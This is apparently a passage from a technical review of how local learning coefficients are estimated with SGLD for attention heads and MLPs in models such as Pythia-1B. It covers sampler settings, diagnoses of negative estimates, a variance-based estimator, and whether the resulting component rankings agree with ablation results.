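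The estimate for the full model thus mostly reflects the effect of a fixed amount of random noise on the network. Since the perturbed loss is close to that of uniform guessing, the size of the estimate depends largely on how low the model's loss was before the noise. A single head has far fewer weights, so noise of the same size should usually do less damage. However, the chains for single heads also ended outside the region.

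Sampling without the gradient takes little compute and is an easy control to repeat on any chain. Even when the draws stay close to the trained weights, it helps show what the estimate measures. For a quadratic loss and converged chains, draws made without the gradient give exactly the rescaled trace. If removing the gradient hardly changes the average loss, the estimate is a trace. If the average loss rises several-fold, the loss was constraining many directions, and the estimate has begun to behave like a count of them.

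### The dilemma

With γ = 1,000,000, all 48 chains stayed inside the region. The full model's average loss was 1.41 nats, barely above its starting value. But the draws followed the localizing Gaussian almost exactly, and the gradient had almost no influence on them.

Ji and colleagues calculate that a chain needs γ of about 700,000 to keep the weights within 5% of their typical size. With this γ and nβ = 636, the quadratic formula gives an estimate of 0.08 for a typical head at the final checkpoint, and this estimate is just the trace of the Hessian multiplied by a constant. Even if all of the head's curvature lay in a single direction, that direction would contribute well under half of the most it could.

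So a pull of ordinary strength lets the draws leave the region, while a pull strong enough to keep them inside turns the estimate into a trace. Ji and colleagues conclude that researchers must impose the region on the draws, and that tuning the chain cannot keep them inside it. Their test doesn't fully support such a general conclusion, because it covers 160 updates of plain SGLD on one model, with nβ no higher than 1,700. Half the conditions also come from steps 0 and 2,000, when the weights were smaller than at the end of training, so the same noise was larger relative to them. Over all components and checkpoints of their large sweep, they predict a median displacement of 2.59 times the weight size, which is lower than the 4.76 they measured in the 24 conditions but still far outside the region.

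### Would another sampler or a longer run help?

Longer chains would move even further from the trained weights. At γ = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the pull takes about 2,000 updates to have its effect, so the chains in the test stopped before they had spread fully. A converged chain would have a spread of 0.1 per weight in every direction that the loss doesn't constrain, which is about eight times the size of a typical weight. At nβ = 636, the loss outweighs the pull only in directions with curvature above 0.16, and the average curvature in a head is less than a thousandth of that.

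Much shorter chains or smaller steps would keep the draws inside, but the estimate would again be a rescaled trace.

Preconditioning with constant scales doesn't change the intended spread either. At γ = 100, it would only make weights with small gradients reach the full spread of 0.1 sooner. It could help with a much stronger pull and a much higher nβ, where plain SGLD is slow, but Ji and colleagues didn't include a preconditioned sampler in the displacement test.

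However, a much higher nβ would keep the draws close to the trained weights without turning the estimate into a trace. For example, limiting the movement of a typical head's weights to 5% of their RMS size requires γ = 400 in relative units. If nβ were 4 million, nβ/γ would be 10,000, high enough for the estimate to behave partly like a count. The average KL divergence would be 0.000035 nats, far below the tolerance.

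The head's total curvature is about 0.1, so no single direction can have more, and the earlier rule for run lengths therefore gives at most about 16,000 updates for such a run. Each update would need gradients from all 128 strings, because with the cross-entropy loss and batches of eight, batch noise could make the variance along the steepest directions hundreds of times too large. One chain would take up to 1,600 times as much compute as a chain in the displacement test, which is feasible for a few heads but not for a sweep of every component at every checkpoint.

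### Settings in other recent work

Other researchers working with large models have moved to a stronger pull toward the trained weights. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used preconditioned SGLD with γ = 50,000, nβ = 300 and ε = 0.0000001 to sample around a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, with 9 billion parameters. *Structural Inference* (2025), an earlier study of small language models, used plain SGLD with γ = 300 and nβ = 30. The intended spread per weight was 0.058 in the earlier study and 0.0045 in the later one.

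A spread of 0.0045 is about 19% of the typical weight in a tensor with an RMS of 0.024, which is roughly the RMS that gives the figure of 700,000 for Pythia-1B. Many Pythia-1B components would stay inside the region at that spread, though the reward model's weights may have a different scale. However, nβ/γ is only 0.006, so an LLC estimate at these settings would in effect be a Hessian trace unless some directions had curvatures in the hundreds.

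*Patterning in Practice* estimates *susceptibilities* rather than an LLC, so this isn't a defect there. Susceptibilities measure how the average of one loss would respond to giving more weight to particular training examples, and they are covariances between losses over the draws. If the draws follow the localizing Gaussian and the losses are roughly linear nearby, the covariance of two losses is the inner product of their gradients divided by γ. It is therefore informative even when the loss doesn't affect where the draws go. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used the results to reweight the training data, and the retrained model's accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark rose by 14.2 percentage points. The improvement supports their covariance estimates, but it doesn't show that the same chain could count constrained directions. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) likewise estimates covariances for each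 attention head, using preconditioned SGLD around a trained checkpoint.

Lee and colleagues had an independent standard for choosing γ, which was the measured effect of removing examples and retraining. In a small linear network, they tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and compared the resulting covariances with that effect. The best match came at γ = 5,000, with an inverse temperature of 1,000. This comparison tests whether the draws are useful for predicting the effect of data, and a different γ might be best for estimating an LLC.

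Whole-model LLC estimates also exist for language models of this size. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) finds that estimates for the Pythia models correlate closely with how far quantization, factorization and other methods can compress them. This is good evidence that the estimates contain information about the models, but weaker evidence that the draws stayed near the trained weights. Quantization moves the weights by a finite amount, so an estimate from distant draws might predict its effect quite well.

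Researchers commonly judge sampler settings by criteria other than distance from the trained weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) sweeps the step size, nβ and γ over several checkpoints to find settings where sampling converges and is stable. A chain can converge and be stable even when its draws are eight times the typical weight size away from the trained weights. Measuring each tensor's displacement and the KL divergence at a few saved draws would catch this, and takes only a few extra passes through the data.

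### Drawing near the weights and reweighting

Ji and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't use a chain. They draw displacements from a narrow Gaussian around the trained weights, discard those outside the region, and weight each remaining draw by exp(−nβ·K), where K is its reference KL loss. The estimate is nβ times the weighted average of K. This method is called *importance sampling*. If the Gaussian draws cover the target distribution well, the importance weights correct for the difference between the Gaussian and the target.

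They applied this to 33 components at all 154 checkpoints. For each component they drew 128 random directions and used each with both signs, giving 256 draws. They repeated this at eight widths r between 0.00625 and 0.4, measured relative to the RMS of each tensor. The next table describes the draws at five of these widths.

| Width r | Cases with all 256 draws inside | Gap between mean loss and its quadratic approximation (median) |
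|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 9.8% |

Discarding draws rarely matters up to about r = 0.1. At r = 0.4 it often does, and the estimate then depends partly on the chosen tolerances.

The same draws can be used at every inverse temperature, because only the weights on the draws change. Ji and colleagues used sixteen values of nβ from 100 to 1,000,000 and accepted an estimate only if it passed two checks, for both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation. First, the 128 weighted pairs of draws had to be equivalent to at least 100 equally weighted pairs. Second, a statistic called Pareto k̂, which measures how strongly a few very large weights dominate, had to be below 0.5. Of about 650,000 combinations of component, checkpoint, width and nβ, 55% passed.

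The failures come mainly from high nβ. If the losses of the draws are roughly normal with standard deviation s, 128 weighted pairs are equivalent to about 128·exp(−(nβ·s)²) equally weighted ones. That is 100 pairs when nβ·s is 0.5, 47 when it is 1 and 2 when it is 2. At high nβ the target is narrow along steep directions, so the Gaussian draws almost never land inside it. For example, if the target's spread is a tenth of the draws' spread in twenty directions, the chance that one draw falls within the narrow range in all twenty is less than one in 10²⁰, so drawing more samples can't fix the problem.

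Passing the checks therefore means that the draws stay near the trained weights, but also that the loss has hardly changed their distribution. Ji and colleagues find that wherever the checks pass, the quadratic estimate agrees with the rescaled trace to within 0.4% (median, for r up to 0.1). As a way to estimate an LLC, the method thus adds little to measuring the average curvature along random directions. It is more useful for showing how far the loss departs from a quadratic, because the estimates from the actual loss and its quadratic approximation use the same draws. Among the combinations that passed, this departure accounted for 2.4% of the estimate at r = 0.2 and 9.5% at r = 0.4.

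For higher nβ, one can draw from the Gaussian that the quadratic loss implies, which is already narrow along the steep directions. Ji and colleagues did this in their test of the quadratic formula. They generated a random vector with covariance nβ·F + γ·I, where F is the Fisher matrix and I the identity matrix, and multiplied it by the inverse of that covariance matrix. They applied the inverse with conjugate gradients, which only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors. All the draws were inside the region, including those at nβ/γ = 10,000. Sampling from the Gaussian relies on the loss being close to quadratic as far from the trained weights as the draws fall, which one can check by computing the actual loss at every draw.

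## Diagnosing negative estimates

A true LLC is never negative, because the volume of low-loss settings can't grow as the tolerance shrinks. An estimate comes out negative whenever the draws have a lower average loss than the baseline L(u₀, v₀), and then something has gone wrong with the assumptions or the arithmetic. There are four usual causes:

- The checkpoint isn't a minimum of the training loss, so the chain moves downhill from the start.
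- The training loss is at a minimum, but the sampler uses other data, on which the loss still slopes.
- The checkpoint is a local minimum, but the chain leaves it and finds a region with lower loss.
- The draws don't really have a lower loss, and batch noise or an inconsistent calculation makes them appear to.

### How a slope lowers the estimate

A slope has the same effect whether it comes from unfinished training or from new data. Suppose the loss near the trained weights is linear, L₀ + g·x, where x is the displacement of the component's weights and g is the gradient with respect to them. The sampled distribution is then

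p(x) ∝ exp( −nβ · g·x − (γ/2) · ‖x‖² )

This is a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in every direction, as for a flat loss, but its centre has moved downhill to −(nβ/γ)·g. The average excess loss is g times that centre, or −(nβ/γ)·‖g‖², and multiplying by nβ gives

estimate = −(nβ)² · ‖g‖² / γ.

Yingjia Cai derives the same formula in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. For a gradient of norm 0.1, the estimate is −0.045 at nβ = 30 and γ = 200, and about −40 at nβ = 636 and γ = 100. Almost all of the difference comes from nβ, because the formula squares it.

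Real losses also have curvature. For a single direction with slope g and curvature μ, and with h = nβμ + γ as before, the estimate becomes

estimate = nβμ/(2h) − (nβ)² · g² · (h + γ)/(2h²).

The first term is the usual contribution of the curvature and the second is the bias from the slope. With g = 0.1:

| Curvature μ | nβ = 30, γ = 200: no slope | With slope | nβ = 636, γ = 100: no slope | With slope |
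|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.045 | 0 | −40 |
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.43 | −2.7 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The estimate of 0.17 in the third row is positive, but it is only about a third of what it would be without the slope. A positive estimate is therefore not evidence that the checkpoint is a minimum.

When the loss outweighs the pull toward the trained weights, the chain settles around the bottom of the parabola, which lies g²/(2μ) below the loss at the trained weights. The estimator multiplies this drop by nβ, so the bias is close to −nβ·g²/(2μ).

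Over many directions, the contributions add up. If every curvature is far below the threshold γ/(nβ), the total is approximately

estimate ≈ (nβ/γ) · ( ½Σμ − nβ·‖g‖² )

which is negative when nβ exceeds Σμ/(2‖g‖²). Both terms shrink in proportion as γ grows, so a stronger pull makes a negative estimate smaller but can't make it positive. Lowering nβ can, but the bias is then still there, hidden under a larger positive term. Raising nβ exposes it: if nβ goes up by a factor of four, the curvature term rises at most fourfold while the slope term rises up to sixteenfold.

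A chain that stops while it is still a random walk behaves similarly. If the average includes all T updates, the estimate is about ¼·nβ·ε·T·(Σμ − nβ·‖g‖²). As nβ increases, this estimate turns negative at twice the value at which a converged chain's estimate would.

One backward pass over the full data set, run before sampling, gives g for every component. A single batch isn't enough, because batch noise doesn't cancel in a squared norm and so inflates ‖g‖². Cai computes the full-data gradient for this reason.

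A checkpoint can also have zero gradient without being a minimum. At a saddle point, the loss falls both ways along some direction, so μ is negative for that direction. With μ = −1, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, that direction contributes −0.09 to the estimate. With the same μ but nβ = 636 and γ = 100, the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak to keep the chain nearby, and the chain moves away from the saddle until the loss curves upwards again.

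The estimate has no true coefficient to approximate at such checkpoints, because the definition requires a ball around the trained weights in which no setting has a lower loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards, and its version of the formula also holds at a local minimum. This requirement is awkward for anyone who studies training, because the most interesting checkpoints are often in the middle of a sudden improvement.

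### What changes for a component

A component's gradient consists of the entries of the full gradient that belong to its weights, so its norm is never larger than the full gradient's norm. The squared norms of separate components add up to the squared norm of the full gradient.

Component-level estimates are not necessarily less likely to be negative, because the positive part of the estimate also shrinks when fewer directions contribute to it. If gradient and curvature were both spread evenly over the weights, a head with 0.2% of the weights would have 0.2% of each, and its estimate would change sign at the same nβ as the full model's.

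In practice, curvature and squared gradient won't be spread evenly across components, so a component can have a negative estimate inside a model with a positive one. Suppose a model has a squared gradient norm of 1 and a total curvature of 100, spread thinly over many directions. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, its estimate is 7.5 − 4.5 = 3.0. If one head has a tenth of the curvature but half of the squared gradient, the head's estimate is 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5, and the estimate for the remaining weights is 6.75 − 2.25 = 4.5. The ranking of components then partly reflects how much each still has to learn on this data.

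### Data the model was not trained on

Changing the data can give the loss a slope at the weights of even a fully trained model. Besides computer code, Wang and colleagues used text they generated with a one-layer transformer, and the weights of their two-layer model need not be at a minimum of the loss on that text.

The loss on a fresh sample from the training distribution also has a small slope at the trained weights. If those weights exactly minimize the loss over unlimited data, the model's predictions match that data, and the sampler uses n new independent data points, then the gradient on those points is pure sampling error, with an expected squared norm of Σμ/n. By the formulas above, this gradient lowers the estimate by a fraction between β and 2β, where β is nβ divided by n. With 5,475 data points, the reduction is at most about 1% at nβ = 30 and between 12% and 23% at the theoretical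 default of β = 1/log n. This effect alone doesn't make estimates negative at the default, but it adds to the effect of any other slope.

### The negative estimates in Pythia-1B

In the displacement test by Ji and colleagues, 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions gave a negative estimate at γ = 100. At the smaller step size, 0.00001, the median was −172 with nβ = 636 and −544 with nβ = 1,700.

They attribute this to the chain fine-tuning the model on the bracket strings. For the full model at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets did fall, from 1.38 to 0.81 nats at nβ = 636.

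The loss can easily fall on this task. At the positions that count towards the loss, the next token in the string is always a closing bracket, but an opening bracket would also be legal at 89% of them. The trained model ranks an opening bracket first at 31% of these positions. A chain can therefore lower the loss by moving probability from opening to closing brackets in general, without matching brackets any better. Pythia-1B learned from ordinary text, where that preference doesn't lower the loss, so its weights are not at a local minimum of this task's loss.

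Dividing the medians by nβ gives the typical drop in the loss, about 0.27 nats at nβ = 636 and 0.32 nats at nβ = 1,700. The estimate became about three times as negative between the two settings, whereas on a linear loss it would have become seven times as negative. The loss had limited room to fall, and the chains lowered it by similar amounts at both settings. The size of these negative estimates is thus mostly nβ multiplied by the available improvement, and it is not a useful measure of how many directions the loss constrains.

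The same model produced no negative estimates in the large sweep, where nβ was 1.77. For an unconverged chain, the slope outweighs the curvature only if ‖g‖² exceeds Σμ/nβ, which is 0.56·Σμ at nβ = 1.77 but 0.0016·Σμ at nβ = 636. In the sweep, the noise in the weights raised the loss enough to hide the gradient's effect, even though the checkpoints weren't any closer to a minimum.

The fine-tuning explanation is consistent with the fall in the loss, but half of the 24 conditions come from steps 0 and 2,000, where the loss would have a slope on almost any data because training is unfinished. Running the same chains with the reference KL loss would test the explanation directly. Computing the loss of a few draws on new bracket strings would show whether the chains learned a general preference for closing brackets or fitted the 128 strings.

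A small experiment by Cai produced a more extreme estimate. Cai trained five networks to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and ran whole-network chains at every epoch (one pass through the training data), with nβ = 10,000. At the random starting weights the estimate was about −15,500, so the average loss of the draws was 1.55 nats below the loss at those weights. The chain had lowered the untrained network's loss from 2.30 nats to about 0.75, slightly below the network's loss after its first real epoch of training.

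In the same experiment, the average estimate was negative through epoch 8, 15 at epoch 9 and 373 at epoch 100. The sign changed because the negative bias from the slope was gradually fading and, by epoch 9, had become smaller than the positive part of the estimate. The early positive values are therefore hardly more trustworthy than the last negative ones. Plotting only the positive estimates would show a steady rise in apparent complexity, but some of that rise comes from the gradient disappearing.

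### When only the baseline is wrong

The estimator multiplies any error in the baseline by nβ. If per-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, a baseline measured on 8,192 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.033 nats. An error of that size shifts the estimate by about 1 at nβ = 30 and by about 2,400 at nβ = 72,000. Repeated chains that use the same baseline share the error, so agreement among them doesn't rule it out.

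Noise in the average over the draws matters less because each draw usually has its own batch. With 200 draws, the error is about fourteen times smaller than with a single batch.

Computing the baseline loss differently from the loss at the draws does more harm than noise does. In the bracket task with four bracket types, 33.7% of the positions count towards the loss. The final checkpoint's loss is 1.38 nats when averaged over those positions and 0.46 when averaged over all positions, with zeros elsewhere. If the baseline used the first average and the draws used the second, every estimate would be too low by 0.91·nβ, which is 1.6 in the large sweep and 580 at nβ = 636. Dropout active in only one of the two calculations has a similar effect.

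All of these errors show up in a run with the step size set to zero. The weights never move, so the estimate should be zero up to batch noise. It is best to compute the loss of the trained weights on the same batches that the draws use and take the difference batch by batch, because hard batches raise both losses and most of the noise cancels.

Measuring the loss at the trained weights more precisely corrects a negative estimate only if error in that measurement caused it. If the draws have a lower loss than the trained weights, the estimate becomes more precise but stays negative.

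### Taking the lowest loss as the baseline

Replacing the baseline with the lowest loss that the chain finds prevents negative estimates, but the result no longer approximates the LLC, even though the formula calls for the loss at a minimum.

Using the lowest recorded loss as the baseline can inflate the estimate when the losses are noisy. Cai shows this with the losses u² and u²v², which both have a true coefficient of 1/2. Each recorded loss was an average of 64 evaluations and still contained noise. With the exact minimum as the baseline, the estimates were 0.53 and 0.40. With the lowest recorded loss, both were about 11. The lowest of the 70,000 recorded losses was about 0.001 below the true minimum because of noise, and multiplying that gap by nβ = 10,000 added about 10 to each estimate.

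In a large component, the method has the opposite problem and underestimates the coefficient. Suppose the true coefficient is 5,000 and the sampled losses follow the gamma distribution from the derivation of the estimator. Multiplied by nβ, the excess losses have a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of only 71. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws is about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the estimate is only about 230. It measures how much the losses fluctuate during the run, and it rises with the number of draws.

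The choice of baseline can determine whether the estimate rises or falls during training. In Cai's digit networks, the estimate rose from −3,161 at epoch 1 to 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100 when the baseline was the checkpoint's own loss. With the lowest loss in each run as the baseline, it fell from 235 to 117 to 91 at the same epochs. With the lowest loss from the final checkpoint's run as the baseline for every epoch, it fell from 4,323 to 503 to 91, but much of that drop came from the falling training loss.

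### The reference KL loss

The reference KL loss removes the slope because every checkpoint is an exact minimum of it on any data. The baseline is then exactly zero, without noise, and the estimate can't be negative. Using this loss for a component requires only the original predictions, which can be stored or recomputed in a second forward pass. Storing them for the 5,475 scored positions takes about 1.1 gigabytes, because each position needs a value for each of the 50,304 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary.

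With the reference KL loss, the estimate measures how tightly the model's current predictions constrain the component's weights. With the cross-entropy loss, it measures how tightly doing well on the data constrains them. The two losses have the same curvature at the trained weights when the model's predictions match the data. In the bracket task they don't match, so the reference KL loss penalizes a change that would improve bracket matching just as it would any other change in predictions. Ji and colleagues wanted this because they compared the estimates with the effect of removing a component, which they also measured as a change in predictions. Using the estimates to infer what a half-trained head has learned about the task would require a separate argument.

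Using the KL loss also removes a warning sign, because the estimate can no longer be negative. In the negative Pythia-1B runs at nβ = 636, the chains ended with a median KL divergence of 1.56 nats. Multiplying that by nβ gives an apparent estimate of almost 1,000 for weights where the other calculation gave −172. A chain that follows the gradient of the KL loss might stay closer, since the gradient would pull it back towards the original predictions. With this loss, a run that has left the neighbourhood of the trained weights looks like a tightly constrained component, so detecting it requires checking displacement and KL at the draws.

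When the draws come from a Gaussian rather than a chain, a simpler way to remove a slope and keep the task loss is to average the loss at offsets x and −x from the Gaussian's center, which cancels the linear term exactly. Ji and colleagues used such pairs in their measurements near the trained weights. This doesn't work for a chain, because its draws have already moved downhill.

### An estimator based on the variance

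The gamma distribution can also be used to estimate λ without a baseline. Its mean is λ/(nβ) and its variance is λ/(nβ)², so (nβ)² times the variance of the loss over the draws estimates λ. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so this estimate doesn't depend on the loss at the minimum. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 for the loss on the full data set.

With batch losses the method has an obvious problem, because the variance then includes batch noise, which the estimator multiplies by (nβ)². Cai's version, the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator, measures that noise and subtracts it:

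1. Run a localized SGLD chain from the checkpoint, and fix in advance which draws to keep.
2. At each kept draw, compute the loss on N fresh batches that play no part in moving the chain.
3. Record the mean of those N losses and their variance s².
4. Take the variance of the means across the draws, and subtract the average of s²/N.
5. Multiply the result by (nβ)².

Cai proves that, on average, this estimator gives the variance of the noiseless loss along the path the chain took. The proof doesn't assume that the chain has converged, so the estimate of this variance can be accurate even when the chain hasn't.

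On the two toy losses, the uncorrected variance gave estimates of 6.8 and 6.7, of which 6.25 was noise in each case. The corrected estimates were 0.58 and 0.43, both close to what an accurate calculation gives at these settings.

For the digit networks, Cai averaged five chains per checkpoint and kept N = 512 batches of 64 images at each draw. The results at three epochs, averaged over the five networks, were:

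| Epoch | Mean-based, checkpoint baseline | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected | Noise share of the uncorrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the uncorrected variance falls and the corrected variance rises in all five networks. The correction therefore changes the shape of the curve as well as its height, which is a good reason to always apply it when computing a variance from batch losses.

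However, avoiding the noise may be easier than subtracting it. The 512 batches contain 32,768 images, more than half of the 60,000 in the training set. Computing the loss on all 60,000 at every draw would take less than twice as much work and leave no batch noise. For a language model, one can define the loss as the average over a fixed set of texts and compute it on the whole set at a limited number of draws.

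The variance also responds to the slope. On a purely linear loss it gives +(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ, the same size as the bias in the ordinary estimate but with the opposite sign. A checkpoint that isn't a minimum can therefore look more constrained than it is, with no negative value to raise suspicion. With curvature, the contribution of one direction is

½·(nβμ/h)² + (nβ)² · γ² · g² / h³.

For μ = 1 and g = 0.1, the variance-based estimate is 0.47 at nβ = 636 and γ = 100, and it would be 0.37 without the gradient. This is much better than the ordinary estimator's −2.7, because the chain has settled near the bottom of the parabola, where the fluctuations depend mainly on the curvature. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, however, the estimate is 0.038 and would be 0.009 without the gradient, so more than three-quarters of it comes from the gradient. Most published work on attention heads uses settings where the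 ordinary estimate is a rescaled trace, and at those settings the variance-based estimate barely depends on the curvature and mostly measures the gradient.

Cai acknowledges the slope effect and tests how much it matters. Subtracting the linear part of the loss from each draw removed the rise after epoch 40 in three of the five networks and made the average change negative. The subtraction can't cleanly separate the contributions of the gradient and the curvature, so this result doesn't prove that the rise is an artefact. Still, the rise has not been shown to be a change in curvature.

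The values also depend strongly on the pull. Cai set the spread of the weights to one typical weight size, twice the limit that Ji and colleagues set for a tensor. Halving that spread lowered the corrected value at epoch 40 from 180 to 65, and quadrupling it raised the value to 840. The value fell before epoch 40 in every network at all four spreads tested, and rose afterward in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and spread.

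All the neural-network results come from whole networks of one small design. Nobody has shown how the method behaves on a single head or MLP, where each evaluation still needs a forward pass through the full model. For now, it is most useful as a second estimate from the same chain. It should agree with the ordinary estimate when the parameters are at a loss minimum and nβ is on the plateau. A large gap is a reason to check whether the loss has a slope at that point or nβ is too low.

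### Clipping and discarding

Setting negative estimates to zero is harmless only if nobody averages or ranks the results afterwards. Suppose a component's estimates are normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging many runs would recover 0.1, but replacing the negative estimates with zero first would raise the average to 0.45, and discarding them would raise it to 0.84. A component with a mean of 10 and the same standard deviation would hardly change. The bias is therefore largest for the least constrained components and the noisiest ones, and the noisiest can then rank above components with less scatter.

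Cai warns that this bias can occur when the noise correction occasionally overshoots. With only two evaluation batches per draw, the clipped estimate for u²v² averaged 1.8 over five trials, compared with 0.43 with 64 batches. The estimates for the digit networks are unclipped, and none was negative.

When a slope causes the negative values, discarding them removes particular checkpoints and components rather than a random subset. A training curve would lose its early part, and an average over heads would leave out those with the largest gradients. The remaining chains at the same checkpoint have the same slope and the same downward bias. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* handled escapes by discarding chains that visit losses below the starting loss. This rule has a similar effect if batch noise or a slope took the chains below that loss.

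It is better to publish the signed values, report the number of negative runs for each component and checkpoint, and mark the negative points as failures of the method. A study that needs a usable estimate at every checkpoint should use the reference KL loss for all of them, because estimates made with different losses are not on the same scale.

### From symptom to test

The sign alone doesn't identify the cause, but the loss trace and a few cheap reruns usually do.

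| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls from the first updates in every chain | A slope at the trained weights | Compute the component's gradient on the full data and compare nβ·‖g‖² with Σμ |
| The estimate is positive on training data and negative on other data | The weights aren't a minimum for the new data | Repeat with the reference KL loss |
| The loss rises at first, then drops suddenly in some chains | Escape to a region with lower loss | Strengthen the pull and see whether the drops disappear |
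| The gradient is close to zero, but chains still run downhill | A saddle point | Look for negative eigenvalues in the component's matrix of second derivatives |
| The estimate is far from zero with a step size of zero | Different data, masks or dropout in the baseline and the draws | Compute both losses with the same code on the same batches |
| The sign changes when one remeasures the baseline | Batch noise in the baseline | Use the full data set, or take differences batch by batch |
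| The estimate is positive at low nβ and negative at high nβ | A slope that the curvature term hides at low nβ | Treat the positive values as biased too, and measure the gradient |
| Some chains are negative and others are huge or NaN | Steps too large for the steepest directions | Reduce the step size before looking for other causes |

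## Judging rankings and training curves

Even when a chain converges near the trained weights and gives a positive estimate, the value depends on nβ and γ. Researchers therefore mostly compare estimates between components or checkpoints. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that any estimate for a transformer is accurate, but they defend these comparisons because they have "reason to believe that the ordinality is correct". If one head's estimate is higher than another's, they expect its true LLC to be higher too.

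### When the order is safe

Suppose the loss is quadratic and, for every threshold, component A has at least as many directions with curvature above the threshold as component B. Then A's estimate is at least as high as B's at every nβ/γ, and A's true LLC is also at least as high as B's. The order can reverse only if one component has more constrained directions and the other has steeper ones, as in the earlier example of 100 shallow directions against 10 steep ones.

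This condition is more plausible for two heads of the same model than for a head and an MLP, because the heads have equal numbers of weights. Ranking the components at several values of nβ/γ partly tests it, though components that keep their order at those values could still change places at others. If two components do change places, their order at any one value is weak evidence of how their true LLCs compare.

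Wang and colleagues used settings with a ratio of only 0.15, so their estimates should rank heads mainly by total curvature unless most of that curvature lies in very steep directions. Consistent with this, they found that the final traces of the heads' second-derivative matrices, which measure total curvature, rank the heads similarly to the final LLC estimates. They argue that the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes, because the trace uses second derivatives at a single point and the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many points. The agreement rules out many computational errors, but both methods could measure total curvature accurately and still rank the heads differently from the true LLCs.

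The trace and the SGLD estimates of the LLC differ over training. The trace curves of single heads were noisier, and one of the two induction heads (heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text) looked more like the heads of another type. For the full model, the trace kept rising late in training after the LLC estimate had mostly levelled off. The SGLD estimates therefore reflect something besides the trace, which could be either sampling error or a better count of directions. The full model's largest Hessian eigenvalue reached about 5,000 on the three data samples that Wang and colleagues used, and their chains would diverge along any quadratic direction with a curvature above 127. They did not measure the spectra of single heads, which may be much less steep.

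### Curves that cluster by head type

Wang and colleagues' main evidence is that heads with the same function have similar LLC curves over training. They sorted the sixteen heads of their two-layer transformer by function: two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads, and eleven "multigram" heads, which have memorized common combinations of tokens. They then ran standard clustering algorithms on the LLC curves, without providing these types, and the resulting groups matched them.

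In layer 1, the algorithms separated the two induction heads from the other six. A random choice of two heads out of eight would match only one time in 28. But the authors chose the number of clusters by eye, and they report that the usual scores for cluster quality did not work well with only eight curves per layer. Also, with two clusters in layer 0, the algorithms grouped one multigram head with the current-token and previous-token heads.

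Clusters fitted to the first model correctly classified most heads in three more models trained from different random seeds. In one model, a previous-token head landed in the current-token cluster, and in another the current-token head did not stand out. Two of the four models developed only one induction head and one previous-token head.

This is good evidence that the estimates contain information about what heads do, but weaker evidence that they rank heads correctly, since curves can cluster correctly even if the estimates rank the clusters wrongly. A more direct test is to check whether heads with higher estimates are more complex by some other measure. In layer 1, heads with higher final estimates tended to have memorized more multigrams, while heads with lower ones could be described by simpler algorithms, such as matching brackets. The number of multigrams is a rough measure of complexity,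 because it comes only from the 1,000 tokens on which removing the head did the most harm.

The two induction heads had almost equal final estimates on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on computer code. From this, Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specializes in patterns common in code. When they removed each head in turn, the examples on which performance fell most without this head contained more punctuation and syntax. This result is more convincing than a similarity between curves because a different method could have refuted the prediction.

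### Ablation measures something else

*Ablation* means replacing a component's output, for example with zeros or with its average over many texts, and measuring how much the model's predictions or loss change. It is a natural comparison for a ranking of components because it shows how much the model depends on each one. But it does not give the true value that an LLC estimate tries to approximate, because the LLC concerns arbitrarily small changes to the weights, while ablation makes one large change to a component's output.

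The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output. Ji and colleagues give an example of a component whose output is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on the token's position and one that depends on the context. Suppose the context term is zero on bracket strings. Replacing the output with its average at each position then changes nothing, so the component appears useless. The loss still constrains the weight on the position term, so the LLC is 1/2. On other text, where the context term varies, the same replacement changes the predictions.

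Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads by replacing each head's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on a different text. The ablation score of one layer 1 head peaked during training with zeros but not with the other two replacements. When they used outputs from a different text, the final order of the heads was "very close" to the order of their final LLC estimates. Ablation showed more clearly that one layer 0 head behaved unusually for much of training, while the LLC curves separated one of the induction heads more clearly.

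### Rankings in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues made the comparison with many more components. They ranked all 144 heads and MLPs of the final Pythia-1B checkpoint twice, once by the local learning coefficients estimated from the Metropolis-corrected chains and once by the KL divergence caused by setting each component's output to zero. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.64 on synthetic bracket strings but only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets.

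For 144 components, a correlation of 0.64 means that a component's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about 35 places (root mean square). A correlation of 0.16 means they differ by about 54 places, compared with 59 for unrelated rankings. The ranking on bracket strings is therefore useful for choosing which components to study first, but not for deciding which of two closely ranked components matters more.

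Some of the 0.64 correlation may also come from the difference between heads and MLPs. Every MLP in the published list of 33 components has more total curvature than every head. If all 16 MLPs ranked above all 128 heads on both measures, with no relation within either group, the correlation would still be 0.30. It is better to report the correlation separately for heads and MLPs.

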